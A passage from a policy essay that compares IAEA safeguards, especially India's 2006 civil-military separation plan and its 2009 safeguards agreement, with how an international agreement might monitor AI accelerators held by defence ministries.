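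Governments also disagree about who should decide how the IAEA monitors South Korea's submarine fuel. At a board meeting on 18 November 2026, China's ambassador said that the board and all member states should decide. The United States answered that the agency already has the authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. Britain regards wider involvement as political interference in confidential technical talks.

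### The same rule for military chips

Under an AI compute agreement modelled on paragraph 14, a defence ministry could take accelerators out of monitoring if it reported how many it had, promised not to use them for certain purposes and returned them to monitoring when they left military service.

The requirement to report a total quantity would probably carry over best to AI compute. A ministry could report 50,000 accelerators as a national total, broken down by model, without giving their locations. Chips are easier to count than reactor fuel because they have serial numbers and are not used up, although some break. Other governments could also use the total to improve their estimates from chip deliveries. If a country had about 600,000 accelerators outside its listed data centres and reported 400,000 as military, it would have to explain the other 200,000.

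The rule about earlier promises could also work for chips. If a supplier sold chips for civilian use only, a ministry could not move them into its exempt stock, and the manufacturer's sales records would help inspectors spot any that were moved. Suppliers could also refuse to sell to a government that had no arrangement, much as the South Korean official expects Washington to do with uranium. Neither measure would have much effect on a state that makes its own advanced chips.

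Canada's case suggests that the exemption should start only when the ministry installs the chips. Monitoring would begin at the chip factory and continue until then, so that no chips went missing on the way. The agreement would also have to cover chips that one country's armed forces send directly to another's, because governments could otherwise use these transfers to avoid the count altogether.

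Inspectors would learn less from chips returned to monitoring than from returned uranium. They could check serial numbers when the ministry sold or retired its machines, and they would notice if 5,000 were missing. But while fuel that comes back with too little uranium is evidence that somebody may have taken some, a chip used for three years to break the agreement looks the same as one used to forecast the weather. Drafters could also treat any commercial work as a return to civilian use, to stop the ministry from renting its chips to a developer that had used up its allowance. Because the chips would stay in the building, inspectors would probably have to find the breach in the developer's records.

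A state's promise not to use exempted nuclear material for weapons has no good counterpart for AI chips. To make a weapon from submarine fuel, a state has to remove it from the reactor, process it chemically and shape the metal. That takes time and special plants, and some uranium will be missing afterwards. If an agreement forbade a ministry with 50,000 chips to train models above a certain size, the ministry could break the rule by loading different software. All the chips would still be there after the run, and the ministry could copy the model's weights to a civilian company.

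The ban on classified knowledge would make this worse. The IAEA can leave a navy's secrets alone because it mainly needs to know where the uranium is. A compute inspectorate would need to know what the chips had been used for, and the same clause would prevent it from asking. Unless inspectors could check the work without revealing its contents, other governments could verify the number of chips but would have only the state's promise about their use. They would still know more than under the weapon states' terms.

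An agreement on AI compute would also need to limit how many accelerators a state can exempt. Paragraph 14 sets no limit on exempt nuclear material, but this has mattered less than it might have because a navy has little use for more fuel than its submarines need. Armed forces could use almost any number of accelerators, and without a limit a government could comply by reporting that it had exempted 5 million of them.

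Drafters of an AI compute agreement should avoid leaving the terms of military exemptions to be negotiated country by country. Australia and Brazil approached the IAEA in 2021 about arrangements for submarine fuel and were still negotiating in 2026. If the compute used to train leading models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow about a thousandfold in five years, so a compute ceiling that took that long to agree would be badly out of date when it came into force.

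## How India divided its nuclear programme in 2006

Because India was outside the NPT, it could use neither the weapon states' voluntary offers nor the submarine exemption. Before 2009 the IAEA inspected only a few Indian plants, nearly all because a foreign country had supplied the reactor or its fuel. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to help reopen nuclear trade with India, and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised to separate the country's civilian plants from its military ones. India announced its separation plan in March 2006 and added details in May.

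### One programme with two uses

In *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, India's Ministry of External Affairs argued that India differed from other states with nuclear weapons because it had not begun with a military programme. Its weapons work had grown out of research on nuclear power and was still "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme", so it would be hard to identify the purely civilian plants.

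A history compiled at the time by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, mostly supports this. The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear explosion reportedly came from CIRUS, a research reactor that used American heavy water supplied on a promise of peaceful use. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India's reprocessing plants separated plutonium both for weapons and for power-reactor fuel. Some critical plants at the Nuclear Fuel Complex in Hyderabad had no duplicates, and A. Gopalakrishnan, a former head of India's nuclear regulator, wanted to keep them out of safeguards until India had built some.

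But civilian and military work were much less mixed at some plants than at others. The Trombay Plutonium Plant, near Mumbai, was used mainly for weapons, and most observers assumed that the Dhruva research reactor was too. The power reactors, fuel plants and breeder reactors were harder to classify as civilian or military.

### The sorting rules

India considered each nuclear facility's type, activities and location, and how much its material mattered to national security. The "overarching criterion" was whether IAEA inspection would harm national security.

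Under this criterion, a reactor that had only ever made electricity could stay off the civilian list if the government thought it might later want the plutonium in the spent fuel. Before the plan came out, some Indian commentators wanted to keep two to four heavy-water reactors off the list for this reason. K. Santhanam, a former defence scientist, thought that CIRUS and Dhruva could supply all the plutonium the weapons needed. K. Subrahmanyam wrote in *The Times of India* that India should put as many power reactors as possible on the civilian list, because they would then run on imported uranium and leave the domestic supply for weapons. None of them based their argument on what the reactors did at the time. Singh told parliament that the government had considered India's "current and future strategic needs", where "strategic" means related to nuclear weapons.

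India also left a facility off the civilian list if it stood in "a larger hub of strategic significance", even if the facility itself normally did no strategic work. The Congressional Research Service gave the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre at Trombay as an example of a hub, and thought the rule suggested that the plan "did not really seek to separate facilities". That seems fair for Trombay. India had bought the fuel core of Apsara, an old research reactor there, from France, and was willing to put the core under safeguards only after moving it off the site.

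India did divide other shared sites. It offered particular plants within the Hyderabad complex for safeguards, and at the Tarapur power station it put units 1 and 2 under safeguards but not units 3 and 4. The plan neither defines a hub nor lists any, so outsiders cannot tell in advance which sites India will divide and which it will exclude entirely.

India also refused to treat a connection to the electricity grid as evidence that a reactor was civilian, arguing that reactors need the grid to run smoothly and economically whatever else they are for. The Congressional Research Service described a stricter approach, in which every power reactor would count as civilian whatever its potential to make plutonium for weapons. That would have put all 22 ordinary power reactors, finished or under construction, and both fast breeders on the civilian list. India's rules left out ten of those 24.

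The plan also had to be credible, affordable and acceptable to parliament, and it could not harm India's research. Foreign governments could complain that it wasn't credible, and American officials pressed for a long list of civilian facilities during the talks, but the plan gave outsiders no way to appeal against a classification. It defined a civilian facility as one that "India has determined not to be relevant to its strategic programme".

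### What India offered and what it held back

The table combines India's plan with the Congressional Research Service's list of what the plan left out.

| Type of facility | On the civilian side | Outside safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal (ordinary) power reactors | 14 of 22 by 2014 | 8 reactors at Kaiga, Kalpakkam and Tarapur |
| Fast breeder reactors | None | The test reactor and the prototype, both at Kalpakkam |
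| Research reactors | Apsara's French fuel core, once moved | Dhruva; CIRUS, until its planned closure in 2010 |
| Fuel production | Selected plants at Hyderabad | The enrichment plant near Mysore and other fuel plants |
| Heavy water | 3 plants, without safeguards | 3 plants |
| Reprocessing | One plant at Tarapur, in campaign mode | Plants at Trombay and Kalpakkam |
| Spent fuel storage | Pools at Tarapur and Rajasthan | Not specified |
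| Research institutes | 9, without safeguards | Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and others |

India expected the share of its thermal reactor capacity under safeguards to rise from 19% to 65% by 2014, but the plan accounted for only part of that increase. Of the 14 reactors it listed for safeguards, four were already under them, and two large Russian ones at Kudankulam were due to be regardless of the plan. By the Congressional Research Service's capacity figures, these six would have made up about 39% of the total for all 22 thermal reactors. The plan added eight Indian-built reactors of 220 MW each, which brought the expected share to 65%.

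The breeders were the most disputed exclusion. A fast breeder can make more plutonium than it consumes, and the plutonium can be good enough for weapons. India said the technology was still at the research stage and needed time to mature. Anil Kakodkar, who then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought safeguards on the breeders would harm India's long-term energy security and its "minimum credible deterrent". He also argued that the breeders would need unsafeguarded plutonium as fuel, so some ordinary reactors had to stay outside safeguards to supply it. Japan and France, by contrast, had put their own breeders under safeguards.

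India planned to close the CIRUS reactor in 2010 rather than open it to inspectors. Canada, which had an agreement with India limiting the reactor to peaceful use, had urged India and the United States in December 2005 to declare it civilian. Closing CIRUS would end its plutonium production, but the plan did not cover the plutonium it had already made. Dhruva, another reactor that made plutonium, stayed outside safeguards. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the two reactors together could make 25 to 35 kg a year, enough for three or four bombs.

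India accepted safeguards in "campaign" mode at the Tarapur reprocessing plant after 2010, so inspectors cover the plant only while it processes safeguarded fuel. If the operator cannot keep that fuel apart from other fuel, the whole batch comes under safeguards during the campaign. India and the IAEA then agree which part of the output stays under safeguards. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that this continued existing practice, so the plan added no new safeguards there, even though India's long-term energy programme depends on reprocessing.

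The nine research institutes include a mathematics institute and a cancer centre. India called them "safeguards-irrelevant", probably because they hold little or no nuclear material. India gave up nothing by declaring them civilian, and the declaration created no work for inspectors. It may have helped foreign scientists, since India expected these institutes to be prominent in international cooperation.

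### Carrying out the plan

The IAEA circulated the plan to its members for information in *Communication dated 25 July 2008 received from the Permanent Mission of India* (2008). A week later, its board approved a safeguards agreement with India, which entered into force on 11 May 2009.

The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) lets India add a facility to the list of safeguarded facilities "on the basis of its sole determination" by writing to the agency. Safeguards apply from the day the letter arrives. To remove a facility, India and the IAEA must jointly determine that it is no longer usable for nuclear activities relevant to safeguards. India had hoped to move facilities on and off the list at will, as the weapon states can, but the United States refused.

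In 2018 a member of parliament asked how India could leave safeguards if the national interest required it. The Department of Atomic Energy replied in *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards* (2018) that the agreement had "adequate provisions for termination". That is hard to reconcile with the termination rule for facilities, which a working reactor could not satisfy. The preamble mentions "corrective measures" that India may take to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies fail, but does not define them. In 2006 the Congressional Research Service had noted that similar words in the plan raised questions about what kind of safeguards India had in mind.

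India had placed 28 facilities under safeguards by January 2020, according to the IAEA's *Addition to the List of Facilities Subject to Safeguards Under the Agreement* (2020). It listed the first 14 in October 2009, made up of six fuel plants at Hyderabad and eight reactors. It listed the last two of the 14 reactors it had promised, at Narora, on 12 December 2014, less than three weeks before its own deadline of the end of 2014. It then added six new reactors, all before they started up, so that inspectors could check them from the beginning.

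India was slower with the storage pools. It had planned to offer those at Tarapur and Rajasthan between 2006 and 2009, but it listed the Tarapur pool only in December 2012 and had still not listed the Rajasthan pool in January 2020. The IAEA's web page *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* includes two later additions, from August 2020 and January 2023, so India may have added the Rajasthan pool since.

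India also had to prepare the plants it listed for safeguards. Ramakumar, a retired official of the Department of Atomic Energy, writes in *An Overview of Important Features of India's Safeguards Agreement (INFCIRC/754)* that the preparations took almost three years. Operators had to adopt new accounting formats, send reports electronically and install remote monitoring in a store for nuclear material.

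India's Additional Protocol entered into force in July 2014. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, it gives inspectors no complementary access to places outside their routine visits, like China's and Russia's.

### India's reactors in 2026

India had 24 working power reactors totalling 8,780 MW in autumn 2026, according to operator figures in Aaj Tak's *भारत का न्यूक्लियर विस्तार प्लान* (2026). Sixteen of them, with 6,380 MW or about 73% of the capacity, were on the January 2020 safeguards list. If neither later addition to the list included a working reactor, the eight outside safeguards are the eight that India held back in 2006. Four are at Kaiga, two at Kalpakkam and two at Tarapur. India is still investing in this group. Kaiga 1 restarted in November 2026 after a refurbishment, according to World Nuclear News' *Start-up milestones for Indian plants* (2026).

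The safeguarded share is still rising. Rajasthan 8, on the list since 2019, achieved its first self-sustaining chain reaction on 30 November 2026, IANS reported in *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Plant achieves first criticality* (2026). Once it enters service, about 75% of the working capacity will be under safeguards. Ramakumar put the figure at more than 76% several years earlier, but that fits the capacities only if he counted four listed reactors that were still under construction. The listed reactors in service at the time made up about 65% of working capacity, as the plan had promised.

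The IAEA counts fewer safeguarded facilities in India than India does, possibly because it groups some units together or leaves out unfinished ones. Hiroshima for Global Peace reports that the agency had 11 Indian power reactors, three fuel plants and two stores under safeguards at the end of 2022. These 16 facilities outnumber the ten under safeguards in the five weapon states combined that year.

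The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor remains outside safeguards. Construction began in 2004, and the reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to The Telegraph India's *India takes second leap towards energy security as Kalpakkam reactor achieves criticality*. Eleven weeks later, engineers were still running low-power tests before connecting it to the grid, according to The New Indian Express's *India's first fast breeder reactor nearing power production at Kalpakkam*. The operator expected to finish by March 2027, Aaj Tak reported.

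India left its prototype breeder reactor off the list of civilian facilities because the technology was immature, but the plan sets no date or milestone for when the technology would count as mature. India promised safeguards on all future civilian breeders, but kept the sole right to decide which ones are civilian. It can therefore start selling electricity from the prototype without reconsidering whether the reactor is civilian.

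Private ownership may not determine whether a plant counts as civilian either, because it is not among the plan's criteria. Indian companies can now apply to build, own and operate reactors under state control, according to *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*, by the New Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA.

### Sorting data centres by India's rules

Some governments may develop AI much as India developed nuclear power, with the same laboratories and computers serving universities, the health service and the army. Suppose such a state has a million accelerators in 30 large data centres and agrees to divide them by India's rules.

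Dividing AI computers by site would be fairly simple. Inspectors can tell one building from another, and India's treatment of Hyderabad suggests that a state can split a shared campus. But putting computers in different buildings separates them less than it separates reactors. Fuel has to leave one reactor building before another can use it, whereas two data halls on the same network can work on the same job without anyone moving a chip. The inspectorate would therefore have to check the connections between the halls as well as the equipment in them.

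The hub rule would do much more damage. If the army kept 5,000 accelerators on a campus that held 300,000, the whole campus would fall outside the agreement. The state would remove 30% of its compute from inspection to protect the 0.5% used by the army. It could do this on purpose by giving its intelligence service a room in its largest data centre. India's plan sets no minimum size for the strategic work that makes a site a hub, and an agreement on compute would need one.

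Moving equipment out of a hub is also more practical for chips than for nuclear plants. A state cannot move a power reactor away from a neighbouring weapons laboratory, but India was willing to move Apsara's fuel out of Trombay so that the IAEA could safeguard it. A compute agreement could require a state that did not want inspectors on a campus either to move the civilian accelerators elsewhere or to count every chip there against its military allowance. Moving them would take time and money, because the new site would need enough electricity and cooling.

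Sorting by declared purpose would work badly in a state with shared AI laboratories. Suppose one team trains a language model that both the tax office and the air force use. Under India's definition, the training cluster would be relevant to the strategic programme and stay outside safeguards. The tax office's servers, which only run the finished model, would go on the civilian list. Inspectors would then see the less important machines, even though the training was as much for the tax office as for the air force.

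A research exception like India's would let a state exclude every cluster that trained new models, because training a new kind of model is research and development in the ordinary sense. India excluded its breeders on the same grounds. The state would then list only clusters that ran existing models, and if those held 65% of its chips, it could announce the same percentage as India. India's 65% covered only power reactors, and did not count the enrichment plant, Dhruva or the reprocessing plant that served the weapons programme. A percentage for compute would be more useful if it covered training clusters separately.

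The rule for removing facilities from the list is the best part of the Indian arrangement to copy. A state would decide which data centres to list, but it could remove one only after the inspectorate agreed that the equipment was no longer usable. That would rule out the last-minute delisting that the American terms allow. The rule would have to cover the chips as well as the building, or the operator could move the chips out and leave the empty building on the list.

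A permanent commitment probably makes governments more cautious about which facilities they list for safeguards. The United States and Britain, which can withdraw plants, offer all their civilian facilities, while India, which cannot, held back eight power reactors. India's smaller programme, with fewer plants to spare for weapons, may explain some of the difference. But drafters who copied India's ban on withdrawal can expect shorter lists.

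India's agreement also does not stop it from building more plants outside safeguards. Other countries can usually tell in advance that a reactor is being built, and Rajasthan 8 was on the safeguards list for almost seven years before it started. A government can build a data centre much faster than that, and can add chips to an existing one even faster. Even an honest division would soon be out of date unless the state also reported how much compute it was adding on the military side.

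## What can cross the line after a programme has been divided

India's separation plan divided facilities into civilian and military, but the uranium and plutonium inside them can move. Fuel that India imports for a civilian reactor may later pass through a reprocessing plant that also handles unsafeguarded fuel, and a reactor that India left off its civilian list can burn imported fuel. India's 2009 agreement with the IAEA (INFCIRC/754) contains rules for these movements. Most are strict, but a few let material out of safeguards. A government can also gain military benefits from civilian supplies without moving any material between the two sides.

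### Safeguards follow the material

Under paragraph 11(c) of the agreement, safeguards cover all nuclear material that a listed facility produces, processes or uses, and all material made with the help of safeguarded fuel. They also cover "subsequent generations" of plutonium and other fissile material. If India burns Canadian uranium in a listed reactor, the plutonium in the spent fuel is under safeguards. If India makes new fuel from that plutonium, any plutonium that forms in the new fuel is also under safeguards, and so on indefinitely. John Carlson, who headed Australia's safeguards office until 2010, calls this the "principle of pursuit" in the Parliament of Australia's *Issues raised in evidence*, part of a 2016 Senate committee report on uranium sales to India.

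The rule also applies in buildings that India left off its list. Under paragraph 11(f), an unlisted plant comes under the agreement while it holds safeguarded material. India must notify the IAEA before moving the material there and wait until the agency confirms that it has arranged its checks. The agency can also review the plant's design. Under the American agreement, safeguards end when material leaves for an unlisted site.

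The agreement on campaign-mode safeguards at the Tarapur reprocessing plant defines a campaign as the time between two wash-outs of the plant's chemical equipment, so that plutonium left in the pipes from one batch does not end up in the next.

### Mixing fuels in an unlisted reactor

Paragraph 25 loosens the rule by exempting some of the plutonium that would be under safeguards only because safeguarded fuel helped to make it. Plutonium from a listed reactor is under safeguards anyway, so the exemption matters for unlisted reactors, such as the eight power reactors that India kept outside safeguards. If safeguarded fuel supplies less than 30% of the fissile isotopes in such a reactor (in fresh uranium fuel, the uranium-235), only a matching share of the new plutonium stays under safeguards.

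The table shows the result for a reactor that makes 10 kg of plutonium.

| Safeguarded share of the fissile isotopes | Plutonium under safeguards | Plutonium exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 kg | 10 kg |
| 20% | 2 kg | 8 kg |
| 29% | 2.9 kg | 7.1 kg |
| 30% | 10 kg | 0 kg |

At 20%, the exempt plutonium amounts to one significant quantity. Going from 29% to 30% brings the remaining 7.1 kg under safeguards, so an operator who wanted exempt plutonium would stay just below 30%. The calculation must be redone whenever the fuel loading changes.

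The exemption is of limited benefit to India because, if the two fuels are alike, adding imported fuel does not increase the exempt plutonium from each tonne of Indian uranium. A core made entirely of Indian uranium yields 10 kg of exempt plutonium, and a core that is four fifths Indian yields 8 kg. The imported fuel lets India fill the reactor when it is short of its own uranium, but India has to let inspectors into a reactor it chose to keep off the list for as long as that fuel is there.

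According to Hibbs (2015), in *India's Bilateral Obligations*, Kalman Robertson, then at the Australian National University, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that India could load a reactor with 25% Australian and 75% unsafeguarded fuel. It could run the reactor only briefly, so that the fuel contained weapons-grade plutonium, then keep a quarter of the spent fuel under safeguards and send the rest to the weapons programme. Robertson called this a significant lowering of the standard in Australia's agreements with Russia and China.

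Paragraph 25 also does not specify which spent fuel makes up the safeguarded share. A heavy-water reactor holds thousands of short fuel bundles, and the operator replaces them a few at a time, so some have spent much longer in the core than others. If India could choose, it would keep the bundles with the best weapons plutonium out of safeguards. India and the IAEA may have dealt with this in their unpublished detailed arrangements.

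### Suspension and substitution

With the IAEA's approval, India can suspend safeguards on material sent for processing or research. Paragraph 26 caps this at 1 kg of plutonium or its equivalent. Paragraph 27, which covers spent fuel sent for reprocessing, has no cap but requires India to put substitute material under safeguards for as long as the suspension lasts.

India can also substitute uranium enriched to at least 90% for up to six months, provided it contains the same weight of uranium-235 as the plutonium it replaces. By the IAEA's own measures, this is a poor trade. If India took 8 kg of plutonium out of safeguards, it would remove a full significant quantity, while the 8 kg of uranium-235 placed under safeguards in return would be only about a third of one. Six months is also longer than the agency's deadlines for detecting a diversion of plutonium.

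Paragraph 30(d) allows a permanent exchange, again only if the IAEA agrees. The replacement must normally be the same element, contain at least as much fissile material by weight, and have a similar or higher concentration of it. India therefore normally cannot put low-grade plutonium under safeguards and take higher-grade plutonium out. But the conditions don't cover chemical form. On the text alone, India could ask to exchange plutonium still in spent fuel for separated plutonium, which is much closer to being usable in a bomb, though the IAEA could refuse.

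The rules for blending are more careful. If India mixed 2 kg of safeguarded plutonium that was 90% fissile with 8 kg of its own that was 70% fissile, the IAEA would keep about 3 kg of the mixture under safeguards, more than the original 2 kg because the mixture is of lower quality. This works only because every kilogram of a well-stirred mixture is the same.

The United States did not want to rely on such calculations for its own fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012), India may reprocess American-supplied fuel only in a new plant dedicated to safeguarded material. The two governments agreed in 2010 on procedures for two such plants, but India had not built either by June 2012.

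### Three streams instead of two

In *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* (2016), Robertson and Carlson argued that the separation plan had produced three groups of facilities rather than two: "civilian safeguarded", "civilian unsafeguarded" and "military". The second group includes power plants that generate electricity for the public but are not under permanent safeguards. Outsiders cannot see how the groups overlap. Some civilian plants may add to India's stock of unsafeguarded plutonium even while operating under parts of the safeguards agreement, as in the example of the mixed core.

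Some of the material outside safeguards is already separated and could be used in weapons. *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism* (Ahmed 2017) put India's stock of separated reactor-grade plutonium at about 5.1 tonnes, or about 640 significant quantities. India calls this stock a strategic reserve and keeps it outside safeguards. India wants the plutonium for its breeders, but Ahmed argues that Pakistan's military planners have to count it anyway, because no inspector can confirm that it will stay out of weapons. India's Additional Protocol does not let inspectors check the stock, because it applies only to the declared civilian facilities under safeguards, according to the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026).

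Ahmed also expected the unsafeguarded group to grow to include four large heavy-water reactors then under construction, but India has since put all four on the safeguards list. Robertson and Carlson's example, the prototype breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, did start up outside safeguards, as they had feared.

Indian experts reject the idea that the agreement has loopholes. *Critical Analysis of India's Safeguards Agreement INFCIRC/754 with the International Atomic Energy* (2019), published in the Indian journal *Strategic Analysis*, states that the negotiators went over every safeguards measure to make sure India had no flexibility to use safeguarded items for unsafeguarded activities. Ramakumar, the retired official who described India's preparations for safeguards, defends paragraphs 11(f), 25, 30(d) and 96 (the blending rule) as standard provisions of the older model agreement that India,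 Israel and Pakistan all use. The IAEA had applied that model in India since 1969 and had concluded every year that the safeguarded items remained in peaceful use. He finds it "very intriguing" that critics objected to these provisions only once they appeared in the new agreement.

He is right about where the clauses came from. An IAEA cover note confirms that the agency's negotiators drafted the agreement from the guidance for agreements of the older type. But a standard clause can still be loose, and anyone can check the arithmetic in paragraph 25. The yearly findings cover only material under safeguards, so the IAEA could truthfully report that all of it had stayed in peaceful use while India made weapons from the exempt 8 kg.

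Another reading of the agreement would narrow the disagreement. India promises not to use any item "subject to this Agreement" for military purposes, and plutonium made with safeguarded fuel meets the definition of such an item. The exemption might therefore remove inspections of the 8 kg without removing the promise. Robert Floyd, then head of Australia's safeguards office, may have had this in mind when he assured parliament that the agreement prohibits military use of Australian material at all times. Carlson told parliament that India could use safeguarded material to produce unsafeguarded plutonium. On this reading, both statements could be correct.

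Robertson and Carlson wanted India to give up the options that let it use safeguarded items to make unsafeguarded material, and to put the most sensitive parts of its power industry under continuous safeguards. If the clauses containing those options are as harmless as Ramakumar thinks, India would lose little by giving them up. But it would be accepting stricter terms than Israel and Pakistan have.

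A country that sells uranium to India cannot easily find out whether any of this is happening to its own material. The IAEA is not allowed to pass on what its inspectors learn, as under the American agreement. According to Hibbs, India's Department of Atomic Energy refused to give Canada and the United States the data to track their uranium through Indian plants. Australia signed its agreement with India in 2014, but a dispute over reporting held up uranium exports until the two governments settled the remaining arrangements in 2026, according to The Wire's *India Australia unlock uranium trade after 11 year wait*.

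### Imported uranium and the uranium it frees

Even if India never used any of these clauses, imported uranium could still help its weapons programme through displacement, because each tonne of foreign uranium that a civilian reactor burns is a tonne that India does not have to supply itself. Inspectors would find nothing wrong, since no safeguarded material would be diverted.

Some Indian strategists saw this as an advantage of the deal. K. Subrahmanyam had recommended a long civilian list for this reason, and two Australian campaign groups quoted him to the Senate committee in 2016. The committee did not answer the point. It recommended the bill on uranium sales and wrote that an earlier inquiry had already addressed many of the concerns raised.

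How much displacement matters depends on how short of uranium India is. The Arms Control Association estimates that India's own uranium could support about 10,000 MW of capacity, or less if some went to weapons. IndraStra's *India From Nuclear Apartheid to Nuclear Multi Alignment* (2016), a weaker source, puts yearly domestic output at 340 tonnes of uranium concentrate, including by-products of other industries, and the needs of India's reactors at 500 to 600 tonnes. On those numbers, India could not have fuelled all its reactors without imports.

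India's weapons programme needs little uranium. A natural-uranium reactor run to make weapons-grade plutonium yields a little under 1 kg per tonne of fuel. The two research reactors that made India's weapons plutonium could produce 25 to 35 kg a year, so they would have used about 30 to 40 tonnes of uranium annually, which India could supply without imports. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) made a similar argument to reassure Indian critics who feared that the deal would limit the arsenal. It saw no reason for weapons production to suffer if India ran its research reactors hard, maintained them well and moved their civilian work elsewhere. Moving the civilian work is also a form of displacement, but it frees reactor space instead of uranium.

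Imports would matter much more if India decided to make weapons plutonium in one of its unlisted power reactors. A 220 MW heavy-water reactor normally uses about 30 tonnes of uranium a year. To make weapons-grade plutonium, the operator would have to remove the fuel about seven times as early, raising the reactor's needs to about 220 tonnes a year. It would produce roughly 200 kg of plutonium a year, enough for about 25 bombs.

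In normal operation, the eight unlisted power reactors would together need about 340 tonnes of uranium a year, which is all the domestic uranium in IndraStra's estimate. To get the extra 190 tonnes, India would have to mine more or idle the equivalent of six 220 MW reactors. Imports do not reduce this burden, but they make it easier to bear because the listed reactors keep running. These rough figures suggest that most of the uranium India saved probably went into electricity from the unlisted reactors, not into bombs.

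Some imported fuel does not displace Indian uranium. Russia will supply fuel for two new reactors at Kudankulam for their whole lifetime under a 2024 contract, according to Wadhwa (2026). These reactors need enriched uranium and came with a foreign supplier, so Indian mines would not have fuelled them. The concern about displacement applies to the Indian-built reactors that moved to the civilian list and could then use imported fuel.

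Nicholas Burns, who led the American negotiations, said in March 2006 that the deal would have no impact on India's weapons programme and that most of the growth would be civilian, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal*. Rust (2008) writes in *Questions Linger about India's Safeguards* that the United States had sought either safeguards on every reactor that made electricity or an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, and that India refused both. An end to production would have made displacement irrelevant, which better accounting on the civilian side could not have done, because uranium freed by imports would have had no weapons use.

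### Tritium from a power station

The United States makes tritium for its warheads in a civilian power station. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, increases a warhead's explosive power. It decays by about 5.5% a year, so a state that relies on it has to keep making more. The United States shut down its last military reactor that made tritium in 1988. Since 2003 it has used Watts Bar, a power station in Tennessee run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility.

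The operators put rods containing lithium into the reactor alongside the fuel. Some of the lithium absorbs neutrons and turns into tritium while the reactor generates electricity for ordinary customers. When the reactor next stops for refuelling, the utility takes the rods out and ships them to a government site in South Carolina, where workers extract the tritium.

The Watts Bar reactor uses spare neutrons to make tritium for American nuclear weapons, but none of its uranium or plutonium moves from civilian to military use. The IAEA does not keep accounts of tritium because it is not nuclear material under the safeguards rules. American policy still restricts the reactor's fuel for this work to uranium that the United States has not promised another country to use only for peaceful purposes.

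India could not lawfully do the same in a listed reactor. Its agreement bans using a listed facility to "further any other military purpose", which would cover making tritium for warheads even though inspectors do not count tritium. The ban does not apply to the eight unlisted power reactors. Each weapon uses only a few grams of tritium, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so a small part of one reactor's capacity could supply many warheads.

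### The same crossings between data centres

Suppose a defence ministry has 50,000 accelerators that its government has kept off its list, and a compute agreement copies India's rule for unlisted plants. Monitors would come in whenever the cluster ran a declared civilian job and leave when it finished. If the civilian jobs took 90 days a year, the ministry could use the cluster unmonitored for the other 275. It could even interrupt a training run for a civilian job, by saving the half-trained model to disk and resuming after the monitors left. Monitoring a cluster only during declared jobs would therefore show little except that the jobs took place. Robertson and Carlson's remedy, continuous safeguards, would work better here too. Even a meter that recorded only how heavily the chips were used would, if it ran all year, show how much work the ministry had left undeclared.

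Paragraph 25 has no workable equivalent for AI models. Suppose the ministry trains a model on 40,000 of its own chips and 10,000 declared ones. The nuclear formula would place a fifth of the model under the agreement. But a model's weights only work together, so nobody can set aside a fifth of them for inspectors as the IAEA can set aside 2 kg of plutonium. The agreement would have to cover the whole model or none of it. If it covered only models that had at least 30% of their training on declared chips, every ministry would have a reason to stop at 29%. A better rule would be to cover any model trained even partly on declared chips.

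The principle of pursuit would then have to apply to whatever the ministry made from that model. This would be harder than with plutonium, partly because model weights can be copied and drafters would have to decide what counts as a later generation. A version that the ministry fine-tuned would clearly count. A separate model trained on the first one's answers is a harder case. Some ministries would respond by doing all their military training on exempt chips, which is what a separation is meant to achieve.

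Swapping chips would be easier to regulate. Two accelerators of the same type are about as interchangeable as two kilograms of the same plutonium, and a ministry might have good reasons for a swap, such as replacing broken machines. But a trade that looks fair can favour one side, as the IAEA's exchange of plutonium for an equal weight of uranium-235 shows. If a rule counted only chips, a ministry could take 10,000 of the newest accelerators out of monitoring and replace them with 10,000 that were a quarter as fast. The rule would also have to compare speed, memory and whether the chips were connected well enough to work on a single job.

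Temporary swaps are riskier for compute than for nuclear material. During a six-month suspension, a ministry could borrow the chips, train a model and return them all in working order. If India used borrowed plutonium in a warhead, it would have to leave its substitute uranium with the IAEA or find other plutonium to return. The chips might also come back altered, so inspectors who relied on monitoring equipment built into them would need to check it for tampering.

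Displacement would probably be easier with compute than with uranium. Suppose the ministry uses 20,000 of its 50,000 exempt chips for translation, document searches and planning vehicle repairs. If it moved this work to rented commercial cloud capacity, it would have all 50,000 chips for training military models, two thirds more than before. The cloud company's declared chips would do exactly the civilian jobs it reported. The ministry would need only a contract and time to move its files, whereas India would need years to turn spare uranium into more warheads.

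The drafters could reduce this displacement by counting rented chips towards the ministry's allowance. If the allowance were 50,000 chips, a ministry that already held 50,000 would have to put 20,000 of them back under monitoring when it rented 20,000. The count would have to cover the whole government, because otherwise the health ministry could move its work to the cloud and lend its chips to the army. A limit on exempt chips would not stop displacement within the limit, but it would cap the benefit, much as an end to Indian production for weapons would have done.

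The by-products of civilian AI could serve military purposes, as the tritium from Watts Bar does. A company running a chatbot on declared chips could also use it to write millions of worked examples, which a ministry could use to train its own model on exempt chips. Monitors who counted chips and large training runs would correctly conclude that the cluster was answering questions. Like tritium, the examples might take up only a small part of the facility's capacity and still be very useful to the military. A ban on any military use of declared chips, modelled on India's, would forbid this, but to enforce it inspectors would need to know who was asking the questions and what they did with the answers.

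## How AI compute differs from nuclear material

Negotiators designed the safeguards rules on withdrawal, exemption and mixing for uranium and plutonium. Applying them to AI accelerators assumes that a chip plays the same part in AI as uranium does in a bomb. That is only partly true, and the differences determine which safeguards tools would work on compute.

### What compute corresponds to

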